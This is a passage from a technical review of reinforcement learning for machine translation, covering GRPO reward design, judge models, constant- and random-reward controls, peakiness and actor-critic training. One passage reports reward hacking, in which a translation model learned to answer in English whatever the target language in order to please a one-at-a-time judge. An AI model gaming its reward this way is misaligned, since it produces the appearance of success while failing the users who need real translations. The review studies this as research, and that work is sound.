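| After GRPO only | 87.1 | 71.4 | 70.7 |

The largest gain from GRPO was in literary quality, but the test and the reward used the same prompt with different language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which may share preferences. The CometKiwi score hardly changed. The human ratings are better evidence. Five evaluators compared translations from four systems and chose the best and worst for each of 200 sentences. A system's score is the share of times it was best minus the share of times it was worst. After GRPO, the score rose from −0.27 to +0.27 for literary quality and from −0.29 to +0.22 for accuracy of meaning. These scores measure only which of the four systems' translations people preferred, not how good any of them were.

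The result also depended on when training stopped. Halfway through, the translations had taken on a classical Chinese style that the judge favoured, and CometKiwi scores had fallen sharply. By the end, the style had disappeared and the scores had recovered. Wang and colleagues regarded the judge's preference for the classical style as a bias, since that style would not suit most books.

Tencent's judge for its HY-MT1.5 models scores readability as well as the four qualities named earlier. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* gives no scores from immediately before the GRPO stage, so the closest comparison is with Tencent's previous model, Hunyuan-MT-7B. On WMT's 2025 test data, XCOMET rose from 0.602 to 0.616 and CometKiwi from 0.674 to 0.689. On translation between languages other than Chinese and English, XCOMET rose from 0.783 to 0.810.

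Hunyuan-MT-7B had also gone through GRPO, with a single overall score as the reward, so this does not compare a model with and without reinforcement learning. It could show the benefit of the new reward only if nothing else had changed between the two generations, which the report does not establish. The smaller HY-MT1.5 model, with 1.8 billion parameters, also learned to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model's token probabilities. In human ratings from 0 to 4, it averaged 2.74 for Chinese and English, slightly above the best commercial system tested, at 2.69. These ratings result from the whole training process, so they can't be credited to its last stage.

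### Scoring the candidates together

All of these rewards score each translation separately, but GRPO needs an accurate ranking of translations that may differ very little. Yang, Cheng and colleagues argue in *GRRM* (2026) that language models rank translations poorly when they score them one at a time. The models often give the same high score to translations of different quality, which makes the gradient vanish. They may also miss a plausible mistranslation when it isn't shown beside a correct translation.

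Their alternative is a judge that reads the source and all the candidate translations together, writes a comparison, ranks the candidates and scores each one. They trained this judge, GRRM, from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on rankings by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how often different scorers ordered a pair of translations correctly. The middle column averages five test sets with human ratings, and the last column covers difficult Chinese and English sentences with idioms, slang and technical terms.

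| Scorer | Human-rated sets | Difficult sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 39% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one at a time | 57% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all together | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 judge with written reasoning, one at a time | 51% | 38% |
| GRRM, all together | 62% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 scorer trained on preferences, one at a time | 63% | 59% |
| CometKiwi (largest version) | 63% | 47% |

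The evidence for joint scoring is strong for judges that write out a score. Part of its advantage comes from ties, because a tied score counts as an error unless the human ratings also tie. But the table does not show that separate scoring is worse in general. On the human-rated sets, CometKiwi and the preference-trained scorer did as well as GRRM. Both score each candidate separately and output a continuous number, which rarely ties.

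GRRM's advantage over them comes entirely from the difficult sentences, and the way Yang and colleagues built that test may exaggerate it. Each pair consisted of an expert's translation and whichever of four machine translations scored highest on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. They assumed that the expert's version was always better. Choosing the machine translation by its BLEURT score favours candidates that score well on a learned metric, which may make the test particularly hard for CometKiwi.

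They then used GRRM as the reward for another copy of Qwen2.5, fine-tuned on Chinese–English translations with written reasoning. The GRPO stage used about 150,000 examples in ten languages. A separate language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the results with the help of references. The average scores for English to seven European languages were:

| Reward | BLEURT | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|
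| Before GRPO | 57.1 | 65.7 |
| BLEURT | 66.6 | 82.0 |
| CometKiwi | 61.4 | 75.4 |
| GRRM | 64.7 | 83.9 |
| GRRM, Chinese–English data only | 61.7 | 79.2 |

The 18-point gain with GRRM comes partly from the data. The model had been fine-tuned only on Chinese and English, and GRPO then trained it on the other languages. With GRPO restricted to Chinese and English, the gain was 13.5 points, so the additional languages account for about a quarter of the 18 points. The gain also reflects a low starting point. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the fine-tuned model scored 67.9 on these languages, below the 72.5 of the standard instruction-tuned Qwen2.5.

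Each kind of test also favoured the model trained on a similar reward. BLEURT ranked the BLEURT-trained model first, and the language model ranked the GRRM-trained one first. GRRM's 1.9-point lead over BLEURT is modest, although GRRM achieved it without references. The lead was larger on difficult Chinese-to-English sentences, at 87.3 to 83.4.

The most direct test of joint scoring is to compare GRRM with the Qwen2.5 judge that scores one translation at a time. The result was extreme. The score under that judge fell to 8.2 because it let the translation model answer in English whatever the target language, a case of reward hacking. The preference-trained scorer had a milder form of the same problem. Joint scoring avoided it, but because GRRM's scores are relative, the best translation in a uniformly bad group still gets a high score.

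### Whether written reasoning helps

Several of these projects adopted DeepSeek-R1's idea that a model should reason in writing before it answers. Feng and colleagues tested this by training one model that was required to reason and another that was not. For English to Chinese, the model with reasoning scored 76.4 on XCOMET and the one without scored 76.0. On literary text, the scores were 66.6 and 66.2. Most of the improvement also came within the first 400 training steps, before the outputs had grown much longer. Feng and colleagues concluded that the gains came from reinforcement learning and that reasoning contributed little.

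An inconsistency in the paper weakens this conclusion. The text describes the model with reasoning as trained on CometKiwi alone, but the scores given for it belong to the model trained on the sum of BLEU and CometKiwi. If the model without reasoning was also trained on the sum, the comparison is fair. If it was trained on CometKiwi alone, as described in the text, it should be compared with the reasoning model trained the same way, which scored 79.4. In that case, reasoning added more than 3 points.

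Yang and colleagues found a clear benefit. They ran the same procedure with and without reasoning, using GRRM as the reward, and gpt-oss-120b scored the translations:

| Test | Stage | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to seven languages | Before GRPO | 75.3 | 65.7 |
| | After GRPO | 78.9 | 83.9 |
| English to Chinese, difficult sentences | Before GRPO | 73.3 | 74.3 |
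| | After GRPO | 79.4 | 84.4 |
| Chinese to English, difficult sentences | Before GRPO | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| | After GRPO | 85.4 | 87.3 |

For the seven languages, reasoning lowered the score by almost 10 points when the model had only imitated examples of it, and raised it by 5 after GRPO. He and colleagues found the same initial loss, but reinforcement learning only brought their reasoning model level with plain fine-tuning. One possible reason is that they measured quality with COMET, which may not reflect improvements that show up in a language model's scores. In the GRRM experiment, too, reasoning made less difference on BLEURT, with 64.7 against 63.4 for the seven languages after GRPO.

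When Wang and colleagues removed the reward for reasoning in their literary translation experiments, the model soon stopped reasoning and translated directly. They then gave a zero reward to any output with fewer than 10 tokens of reasoning, and the model wrote empty phrases about needing to understand the sentence. The translation score alone was therefore not enough to sustain useful reasoning, even though both versions ended with lower scores than the full method on every metric. Even with the full reward, the average length of the reasoning fell from more than 800 tokens to about 100 before rising to 200, and a penalty on long reasoning slowed the improvement.

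## Controlled tests of whether the reward causes the improvement

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own translations and often makes it more certain of its choices. Either change could raise the model's score regardless of the reward used. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers can repeat the training with a reward that carries no information about translation quality and keep everything else the same.

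### A constant reward that worked as well as BLEU

Choshen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2019. They trained a German–English Transformer by maximum likelihood on WMT 2015 data, then continued training it with REINFORCE. The reward for each token was the average BLEU score of 20 sampled completions of the sentence. Test-set BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the REINFORCE training with a constant reward of 1 for every token, BLEU rose to 30.72.

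Subtracting a baseline that brought the expected reward to zero stopped the model from learning. This would be surprising if the gain came from the information in the reward, because a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged and normally reduces its noise. The result fits better with a gain that comes from reinforcing whatever the model samples.

A constant reward should not change the model on average, because its expected gradient is zero for the same reason that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But each individual update still makes the sampled translation more probable. The next table shows one update to the three-sentence example, with a reward of 1 and a step size of 1. Entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly over many options, and zero when one option has all of it.

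| Sampled translation | Chance of sampling it | New probability of A | New probability of B | New probability of C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.90 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.741 | 0.075 | 0.184 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.413 | 0.308 | 0.279 | 1.08 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.322 | 0.088 | 0.590 | 0.89 |

The average change in each logit is zero, but the average entropy falls to 0.81 and the average probability of whichever translation is most likely rises from 0.60 to 0.66. Random updates tend to spread the logits apart, and the softmax turns a wider spread into a more concentrated distribution. For small steps, the average effect is proportional to the square of the step size, so it depends heavily on the learning rate.

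Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, where peakiness is the probability the model puts on its few most likely tokens. They drew 10,000 next-token distributions from a pretrained translation model and applied one constant-reward update to each, which lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. In the full translation experiment with the BLEU reward, the average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

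Choshen et al. (2020) suspected that peakiness, the concentration of probability on the most likely tokens, also caused the gain in BLEU, but the evidence for this is weaker. If training only sharpened every distribution, the order of the tokens would stay the same and greedy decoding would produce the same translations. Beam search could still choose differently, because it compares products of probabilities. However, training with a constant reward also made some reference tokens the most probable, in a pattern similar to that of the real reward, so it did more than sharpen the distributions. The experiment is good evidence that the gain in this setup did not need an informative reward, but it does not establish what caused the gain.

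### What a model can learn from its own samples

Even an informative reward can only reinforce translations that the model samples. Choshen and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting with probabilities from a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most probable at the start, and 0 for the rest. REINFORCE made the best token the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the number they estimated for a real training run.

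Minimum risk training (MRT) with 20 samples gave similar results. It moved the best token from second place to first but had difficulty moving it up from third or lower. Peakiness rose only slightly, probably because MRT compares the samples with one another, so tokens outside the sample do not lose probability.

The exact gradient explains why progress is so slow. Suppose a token with a reward of 1 has almost all the probability and the best token has a small probability $\epsilon$. The expected reward is then about $1+\epsilon$. The gradient for each logit is the token's probability times its advantage, which is about $+\epsilon$ for the best token and $-\epsilon$ for the leading one. With the simulation's learning rate of 0.1, the gap between the two logits closes by about $0.2\,\epsilon$ per step. The best token needs roughly $5/\epsilon$ steps to catch up, which is 5,000 steps for a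 probability of 0.001 and 500,000 for a probability of 0.00001. Early sharpening therefore slows learning long afterwards, because it lowers $\epsilon$ before the model has found the better token.

In Choshen and colleagues' translation model, the reference token already ranked first in about two thirds of contexts. It ranked fourth or lower in about half of the rest, so roughly one token in six ranked too low to reach first place, judging by the simulation. This probably overstates the problem, because the reference token is often only one of several good choices, and a real network shares its parameters across sentences, so it can learn a word in one context and use it in another. The simulation also used no negative rewards and no baseline.

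The same limit applies to whole sentences in methods such as GRPO. If a translation has a probability of 0.1, a group of eight samples has a $0.9^8$, or 43%, chance of missing it. For a probability of 0.01, the chance is 92%. Even 0.1 is high for a particular sentence, since 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a sentence probability of only 0.12. However, the model does not need to sample one exact sentence, because any sample that contains the better word can make that word more probable.

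Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out how often a group produces an update but contains no example of a particular kind of correct answer. If all correct answers together have probability $\mu$, the kind in question has probability $\tau$, and the group has $N$ samples, the chance is

$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N$$

The last two terms remove groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, since these give no update. With $\mu=0.5$ and $\tau=0.1$, the result is 40% for groups of two, 57% for four, 43% for eight and 3% for 32. Medium-sized groups can therefore be the worst choice when answers are either right or wrong. Translation scores rarely tie, so only the first term matters and larger groups always help.

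An update can also make a rare correct answer less likely if that answer was not sampled. Plyusov and colleagues showed that the total probability of correct answers can rise while the probability of the unsampled ones falls. They found signs of this in mathematics, where models trained with groups of eight samples were more accurate on a single attempt than those trained with groups of two, but solved fewer problems within 256 attempts. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) ranked correct solutions by their probability before GRPO and found that training usually raised the probability of those that were already likely, but almost never that of the least likely ones.

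*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) illustrates the exploration limit in translation. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model three times with GRPO on languages the model did not know, changing only the prompt and keeping the reward, optimiser and amount of training the same. With only the request to translate, the model stopped improving within about 50 steps and stayed close to its untrained level. With example translations in the prompt, it ended 33 points higher, and with a dictionary as well, it kept improving throughout the run. Examples and dictionaries also help an untrained model, so the gap is not all due to learning. But the run without them shows that a usable reward produces little improvement when the model has no good translations to sample.

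### Tests under domain shift

Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the constant-reward test in 2021 and added a condition in which the model had more to learn. In the in-domain case, they pretrained a German–English Transformer on IWSLT14, a collection of translated talks, and applied reinforcement learning to the same data. In the domain-shift case, they pretrained on the WMT data and applied reinforcement learning to the talks. They used BLEU as the reward in both cases and ran each experiment three times. The table shows BLEU on the talks with a beam size of five. The last column shows the relative rise in the average probability of the most likely token under domain shift.

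| Training after pretraining | BLEU, in-domain | BLEU, domain shift | Rise in top-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 | |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| Self-training on the model's own translations | | 20.35 | 99% |
| REINFORCE | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| REINFORCE, rewards rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 | 88% |
| REINFORCE with average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
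| The same, with a sampling temperature of 0.95 | 34.51 | 24.86 | 95% |
| MRT with five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on references | | 29.38 | 25% |

In-domain, even the best method gained only about half a point. Under domain shift, REINFORCE with a baseline achieved half of the gain from supervised fine-tuning, and MRT achieved about three quarters, although neither trained directly on the reference translations. MRT did best despite the proof that it does not necessarily maximise expected reward. However, it received five scores per source sentence while REINFORCE received one, so the comparison does not show that MRT's objective is better.

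The constant reward did not improve the model under domain shift. All three runs scored exactly 20.35, which suggests that every later version of the model was worse and early stopping kept the original. With a learning rate ten times lower, the gain was only 0.09 BLEU. The constant reward also lowered the average probability of the reference tokens by 0.12, while REINFORCE with the BLEU reward raised it by 0.10.

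These results rule out peakiness as a general explanation. The constant reward made the model the most peaked but did not improve it, while supervised fine-tuning improved it the most and increased peakiness the least. Rescaling the rewards added almost a point to plain REINFORCE without making the model more peaked.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer's temperature tests are less decisive. At a sampling temperature of 1.2, peakiness rose by 79% and BLEU reached only 21.58. At 0.8, peakiness rose by 95% and BLEU reached 23.82. On its own, this pattern could mean that peakiness helps, but there is a simpler explanation, which is that a model in an unfamiliar domain samples too many poor translations at high temperatures. In-domain, changing the temperature made almost no difference.

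They also tested whether unlikely tokens can move up, by counting how many reference tokens held each rank before and after in-domain training. Both a higher temperature and a baseline moved more of them out of the lowest rank. This contradicts the strongest reading of the simulations, that low-ranked tokens cannot move at all, but a token has to get near the top before it affects the output. Choshen and colleagues had also seen signs of reference tokens rising from very low ranks to somewhat higher ones, but thought the tokens' probabilities were still too small to matter.

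Several differences could explain why the two papers disagree:

- **Data.** Choshen and colleagues continued training on the same corpus as in pretraining, where an informative reward had little left to teach. A gain of 0.4 BLEU is small enough to have other causes.
- **Learning rate.** Their rate was 0.005, with a warm-up and decay. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used 0.00001 in-domain and 0.0001 under domain shift.
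- **Reward.** Choshen and colleagues estimated a separate reward for each token from 20 completions, while Kiegeland and Kreutzer gave the whole sentence one score.
- **Model size.** Choshen and colleagues' network used vectors of 512 numbers, compared with 256 or 128 in the later experiments.

In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's in-domain test, the constant reward raised the top token's probability by only 1%, possibly because of the learning rate. The sharpening that was supposed to improve BLEU therefore never occurred, and the test does not show whether it would have helped. The result does not refute the 2019 finding, but it does show that a constant reward does not reliably improve a model.

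Baselines also had different effects in the two papers, preventing learning in one and adding almost two BLEU points under domain shift in the other. The simplest interpretation is that the reward matters when it provides information the model has not already learned from its training data, and that small in-domain gains should not be credited to the reward without a control.

### Repairing exposure bias

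Policy gradients might also help by reducing exposure bias. A model trained only on reference prefixes may learn to rely too much on the preceding words and too little on the source.

Wang and Sennrich looked for this problem under domain shift, where early mistakes are common. They trained German–English models on medical text and tested them on computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Human annotators counted hallucinations, meaning translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. One model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it". After MRT, it produced "We have found it".

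MRT reduced hallucinations on the unfamiliar texts from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another. The second model's ordinary training used label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the reference token to other tokens. Its BLEU rose from 11.2 to 12.0 on the unfamiliar texts but went from 58.9 to 58.8 on medical text, the training domain, so an in-domain test would not have shown the benefit.

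Label smoothing alone raised BLEU on the unfamiliar texts by 1.5 points, more than MRT did, but reduced hallucinations only from 35% to 33%. MRT therefore seems to affect hallucination in particular and not just general quality.

To examine the cause, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities the model gave to correct translations and to unrelated medical sentences of the same length. After maximum likelihood training, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only at the first few tokens. At later tokens the probabilities were about the same, so a translation that had started wrongly incurred almost no further penalty. MRT widened the gap at later positions. The small gap after maximum likelihood training also explains why a larger beam, which keeps more candidates with bad openings, can lower quality. When the beam grew from 4 to 50, BLEU fell from 11.2 to 9.4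 for the label-smoothed model, but only from 12.0 to 10.9 after MRT.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured reliance on the source directly. Their method traces each prediction back through the network and divides the credit between the source tokens and the preceding target tokens, so that the shares add up to one. They gave several models fluent prefixes unrelated to the source. The MRT model relied on the source more than the others did, and its source contributions were concentrated on fewer tokens.

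Target-side word dropout, which uses no reward, also made the model rely more on the source, though less than MRT did. This method replaces 10% of the tokens in the reference prefix with random ones during training. Replacing source tokens made the model rely less on the source. Part of MRT's effect may therefore come from training on imperfect prefixes rather than from the quality score, but in this comparison Voita and colleagues measured the influence of the source, not how often the models hallucinated.

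Wang and Sennrich's comparison changes two things at once, because MRT both trains on the model's own translations and uses BLEU to tell good ones from bad. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's controls help to separate them. Self-training and the constant reward also trained the model on its own translations, but neither improved BLEU under domain shift. Without a score, the model reinforces its mistakes along with everything else. Training on its own translations therefore can't explain the gains under domain shift by itself, though it could still contribute when combined with a useful reward. Nobody counted hallucinations in those controls.

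### Uninformative rewards in newer language models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a constant or random reward on a large language model trained for translation. The constant-reward test would not work with GRPO, because identical rewards make every advantage zero. The equivalent test is to assign rewards at random, for instance by tossing a coin for each translation. These rewards still differ within a group, so they produce updates, but they favour no translation on average.

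The nearest published test swaps one meaningful reward for another. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) trained a Tibetan–Chinese translation model with several rewards under otherwise identical settings and measured how close the output was in meaning:

| Reward | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity and a check on the output language | 0.716 |
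| BLEU and the language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, embedding similarity and the language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and embedding similarity | 0.231 |

Removing the language check cut the score by more than half, so the choice of reward affects what the model learns. The ranking of the other three rewards is less reliable, because the test measure resembles the embedding reward. Such a comparison also can't measure how much the model would have improved with no useful reward, because a bad reward can do harm even if a good one adds little.

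Research on mathematical reasoning is a reason to run the missing test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. These gains largely vanished on a newer set of problems, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes experiments in which random rewards did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

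One proposed cause is contamination. Given the first 60% of each benchmark problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, while a Llama model did so in 3.8%. Random rewards may only have helped the Qwen model recall answers it had already seen.

Another possible cause is clipping, which brings back a form of the peakiness effect. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how random rewards change entropy. Without clipping, entropy does not change to first order in the step size, which matches the constant-reward example. The upper clipping limit lowers entropy because it mainly stops rare tokens from gaining further probability, while the lower limit raises entropy because it protects those tokens from further losses. Both effects hold when a few tokens have most of the probability,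 as in pretrained language models. Park and colleagues found that falling entropy consistently accompanied the gains from random rewards.

The starting model also matters. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo model on the same answers to synthetic mathematics problems, with the same random rewards. The earlier version came from the end of general pretraining, and the later one from shortly after the developers had begun to train on more carefully selected data. When both trained on answers from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one 4.5. When both trained on answers from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Because the problems were synthetic, memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Mao and colleagues argue that training can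 bring out an ability the model already has, even when the reward does not identify the correct answers.

Translation models could gain in the same way. MT-R1-Zero also started from Qwen2.5 base models, though not the math version, and part of its improvement came from learning to respond with a translation at all. A run with random quality scores and the same penalty for a wrong format would show how much of the improvement depended on BLEU or CometKiwi.

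## Ablation experiments on sampling, sparse rewards and finer credit

An ablation changes or removes one part of a training method and keeps the rest. Many ablations in this field deal with sparse rewards, which cause two difficulties. First, an untrained model almost never earns a reward. In the German–English data that Ranzato and colleagues used, the English vocabulary had 22,822 words. Twenty words drawn from it at random have about a 1.5% chance of including any word of a 17-word reference, and a single match would give a GLEU of only 0.014. Second, even a trained model gets only one number per sentence, which does not identify the wrong word.

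### Handing over the end of the sentence first

Ranzato and colleagues addressed the starting problem with MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce). For translation, they cut sentences to 25 tokens and trained the model by maximum likelihood for 25 epochs (passes through the data). For the next five epochs, they trained it with cross-entropy on the first 22 tokens of each reference and with REINFORCE on the last three, which the model generated itself, using BLEU as the reward. Every five epochs, they switched another three tokens from cross-entropy to REINFORCE. On this schedule, cross-entropy covers only the first token by the eighth stage. For summarization and image captioning, they switched two tokens at a time.

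Starting at the end keeps the search small. If 50 words were plausible at each position, there would be 125,000 possible three-word endings but about $3\times10^{42}$ possible 25-word sentences. The reward is also easier to interpret, because reference words fill the rest of the sentence, so only the last few words can change the score.

With greedy decoding, MIXER raised translation BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73. Data as Demonstrator, which mixes the model's own words into the training prefixes but uses no sentence-level reward, reached 20.12, so about four fifths of the gain was possible without the reward. The reward mattered more in summarization, where ROUGE-2, a measure of shared word pairs, was 13.01 with maximum likelihood, 12.18 with Data as Demonstrator and 16.22 with MIXER.

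The gradual schedule may not be necessary, because pretraining alone seems to solve most of the problem of starting from a random model. Ranzato and colleagues found that mixing the two losses without the schedule failed to train a randomly initialized model. But Bahdanau and colleagues pretrained a model on the same data, applied REINFORCE to whole sentences straight away, and raised greedy BLEU from 19.33 to 20.92. This matches MIXER's final score, although the gain was smaller because their model started 1.6 points higher.

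### Fewer actions to choose from

Useful samples might also become more common if the model had fewer tokens to choose from. In *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Sentence Generation by Vocabulary Prediction*, Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2018) trained a separate network to predict which words would appear in a source sentence's translation. The translation model then chose only among the 1,000 most likely words, in training and at inference. For most data sets, these covered about 95% of the words in the references.

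Using small vocabularies instead of the full one made REINFORCE 2.7 times as fast on two million English–Japanese sentence pairs and cut memory use by more than half. REINFORCE improved translation about as much either way, adding 0.79 BLEU with the small vocabularies and 0.77 with the full one, averaged over four language pairs. The gains were probably similar because the pretrained model would rarely have sampled the excluded words anyway.

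Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, instead cut the whole target vocabulary from between 17,000 and 31,000 tokens to 1,000, so that the model had to build most words from pieces. They used minimum risk training combined with the likelihood loss. The table gives BLEU for translation into English:

| Vocabulary | Stage | German | Czech | Russian | Turkish |
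|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Before | 25.07 | 15.16 | 16.67 | 12.76 |
| | After | 25.67 | 15.33 | 16.90 | 12.98 |
| Small | Before | 21.83 | 13.79 | 14.63 | 10.37 |
| | After | 23.23 | 14.62 | 15.73 | 11.96 |

The average gain was 1.2 points with the small vocabulary and 0.3 with the large one, but the small-vocabulary models started lower and had more room to improve. Even after reinforcement learning, all four scored below the large-vocabulary models trained without it. The movement of reference tokens in the model's ranking is better evidence for the effect of vocabulary size. As tokens moved up towards first place, training reduced the share of reference tokens at 83 of the first hundred ranks with the small vocabulary, but at only two with the large one.

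Yehudai and colleagues also tried to get the benefit of fewer actions without changing the vocabulary. A translation model's last layer holds one vector per token, and a token's raw score depends on how well its vector matches the decoder's current state. If "box" and "boxes" have similar vectors, an update that favours one also favours the other, so the model has fewer things to learn separately. The researchers took these vectors from BERT, a language model trained on far more text, and froze them. This version scored 1.5 BLEU points higher on average than ordinary reinforcement learning, and two professional annotators rated its translations higher in all four languages.

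Most of that advantage came from BERT before reinforcement learning began: maximum likelihood training was already 1.1 points better with BERT's vectors than without them. The average gain from reinforcement learning rose from 0.2 to 0.6 points, so similar vectors for similar words do seem to help, but by much less than the total advantage.

### Rewarding each word for the change in score

Reward shaping deals with the problem of credit. Bahdanau and colleagues scored every prefix of a sampled translation as if it were complete, and gave each token the change in score that it caused:

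$$r_t=R(\hat y_{\le t})-R(\hat y_{<t})$$

Here $R$ is the score, and an empty translation scores zero. In the running example, the reference is "the house is small" and the model has written "the house is little". With GLEU as the score, the rewards are:

| Token | GLEU of the prefix | Reward for the token | Reward from this token onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| house | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
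| is | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| little | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| end | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards add up to the final score because each prefix score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t=R(\hat y_{\le 1})-R(\hat y_{<1})+R(\hat y_{\le 2})-R(\hat y_{<2})+\dots=R(\hat y)$$

The policy gradient credits each token with the rewards from its position onwards. By the same cancellation, these add up to $R(\hat y)-R(\hat y_{<t})$, the final score minus the score of the prefix. The prefix score depends only on earlier tokens, so it is a valid baseline. Shaping therefore does not change the expected gradient of REINFORCE and can only change the noise. Bahdanau and colleagues rely on a more general theorem, proved by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999, that shaping of this kind does not change the optimal policy.

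Shaping can greatly reduce the noise in the updates. Suppose that after "the house is", the model chooses "little" with probability 6/7 and "small" with probability 1/7. Without shaping, the reward is 0.6 for "little" and 1.0 for "small", and the update to the raw score of "small" has a variance of 0.109. With shaping, the rewards are 0 and 0.4, and the variance falls to 0.014. The average update is 0.049 in both cases. At the start of the sentence, though, the prefix score is zero, so the first word still gets credit for everything that follows. Shaping also can't correct the metric, which gives "little" no credit here although it means the same as "small".

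GRPO gives every token of a sample the same advantage. *PAMT* (2026) extends it with rewards for individual steps of the model's output. A step's reward is positive if the step makes the reference translation easier for a fixed copy of the model to predict, and is spread evenly over the step's tokens.

### The actor-critic algorithm and its results

The 2016 algorithm trains the translation model, called the actor, alongside the critic in these steps:

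1. Train the actor by maximum likelihood.
2. Freeze the actor and train the critic on its sampled translations.
3. Sample a translation $\hat y$ from a delayed copy of the actor, $p'$.
4. For each position, compute a target for the critic from the shaped reward and the predictions of a delayed copy of the critic, $Q'$: $q_t=r_t+\sum_a p'(a\mid\hat y_{\le t},x)\,Q'(\hat y_{\le t},a)$.
5. Move the critic's prediction for the sampled token towards $q_t$, and pull its predictions for all tokens slightly towards their mean.
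6. Update the actor in the direction $\sum_t\sum_a Q(\hat y_{<t},a)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(a\mid\hat y_{<t},x)$, which raises the probability of tokens with high predicted values. Some versions add the likelihood gradient with a weight of 0.1.
7. Move each delayed copy one ten-thousandth of the way towards the current network, and return to step 3.

The trained critic made sensible predictions. For a sentence with the reference "and there's one I want to talk about", it predicted the highest values for "and", "there" and "but" as the first word.

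The next table gives BLEU with greedy decoding and with beam search. "Small" is the German–English data set with about 153,000 sentence pairs, on which Bahdanau and colleagues tried two encoders. "Large" is the English–French set with more than 12 million pairs.

| Training | Small, first encoder | Small, better encoder | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 19.33 / 21.46 | 25.82 / 27.56 | 29.33 / 30.71 |
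| REINFORCE, linear baseline | 20.92 / 21.35 | | |
| REINFORCE, critic as baseline | 22.24 / 22.58 | 27.42 / 27.75 | |
| Actor-critic | 21.66 / 22.45 | 27.27 / 27.75 | |
| REINFORCE, critic as baseline, plus likelihood | | 27.70 / 28.30 | 29.83 / 30.37 |
| Actor-critic plus likelihood | | 27.49 / 28.53 | 30.85 / 31.13 |

Actor-critic training clearly beat REINFORCE with a simple baseline, but had mixed results against REINFORCE with the critic as its baseline.

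The gains are much smaller with beam search than with greedy decoding. On the large set, actor-critic training with likelihood added 1.5 points to greedy decoding but only 0.4 to beam search. On the small set, plain REINFORCE added 1.6 points with greedy decoding but was no better than maximum likelihood with beam search. In Hashimoto and Tsuruoka's largest experiment, the gains were 1.3 with greedy decoding and 0.5 with beam search. These models partly learned to find by greedy decoding the translations that beam search would have found anyway. This saves time in use, but greedy scores alone exaggerate the improvement in quality.

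Bahdanau and colleagues then removed parts of the algorithm one at a time and compared the best validation BLEU within ten epochs:

| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Complete | 23.16 |
| No delayed actor | 22.88 |
| No reward shaping | 22.61 |
| No pull towards the mean | 20.55 |
| Critic trained on the final outcome only, without step 4 | 16.36 |
| No delayed critic | 8.14 |

Shaping added about half a point. It can help a critic more than it helps REINFORCE because, without shaping, information about the final score reaches the early positions only through a chain of the critic's own predictions, one position at a time. Shaped rewards give the critic a measured reward at every position.

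Bahdanau and colleagues also noticed that the actor tended to become almost deterministic, which makes its gradient vanish. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (Dai, Xie and Hovy, 2018) counters this by adding a small multiple of the entropy of the model's next-token distribution to the shaped BLEU reward at each position. The critic predicts both terms, so the update favours words that can be followed by several good continuations.

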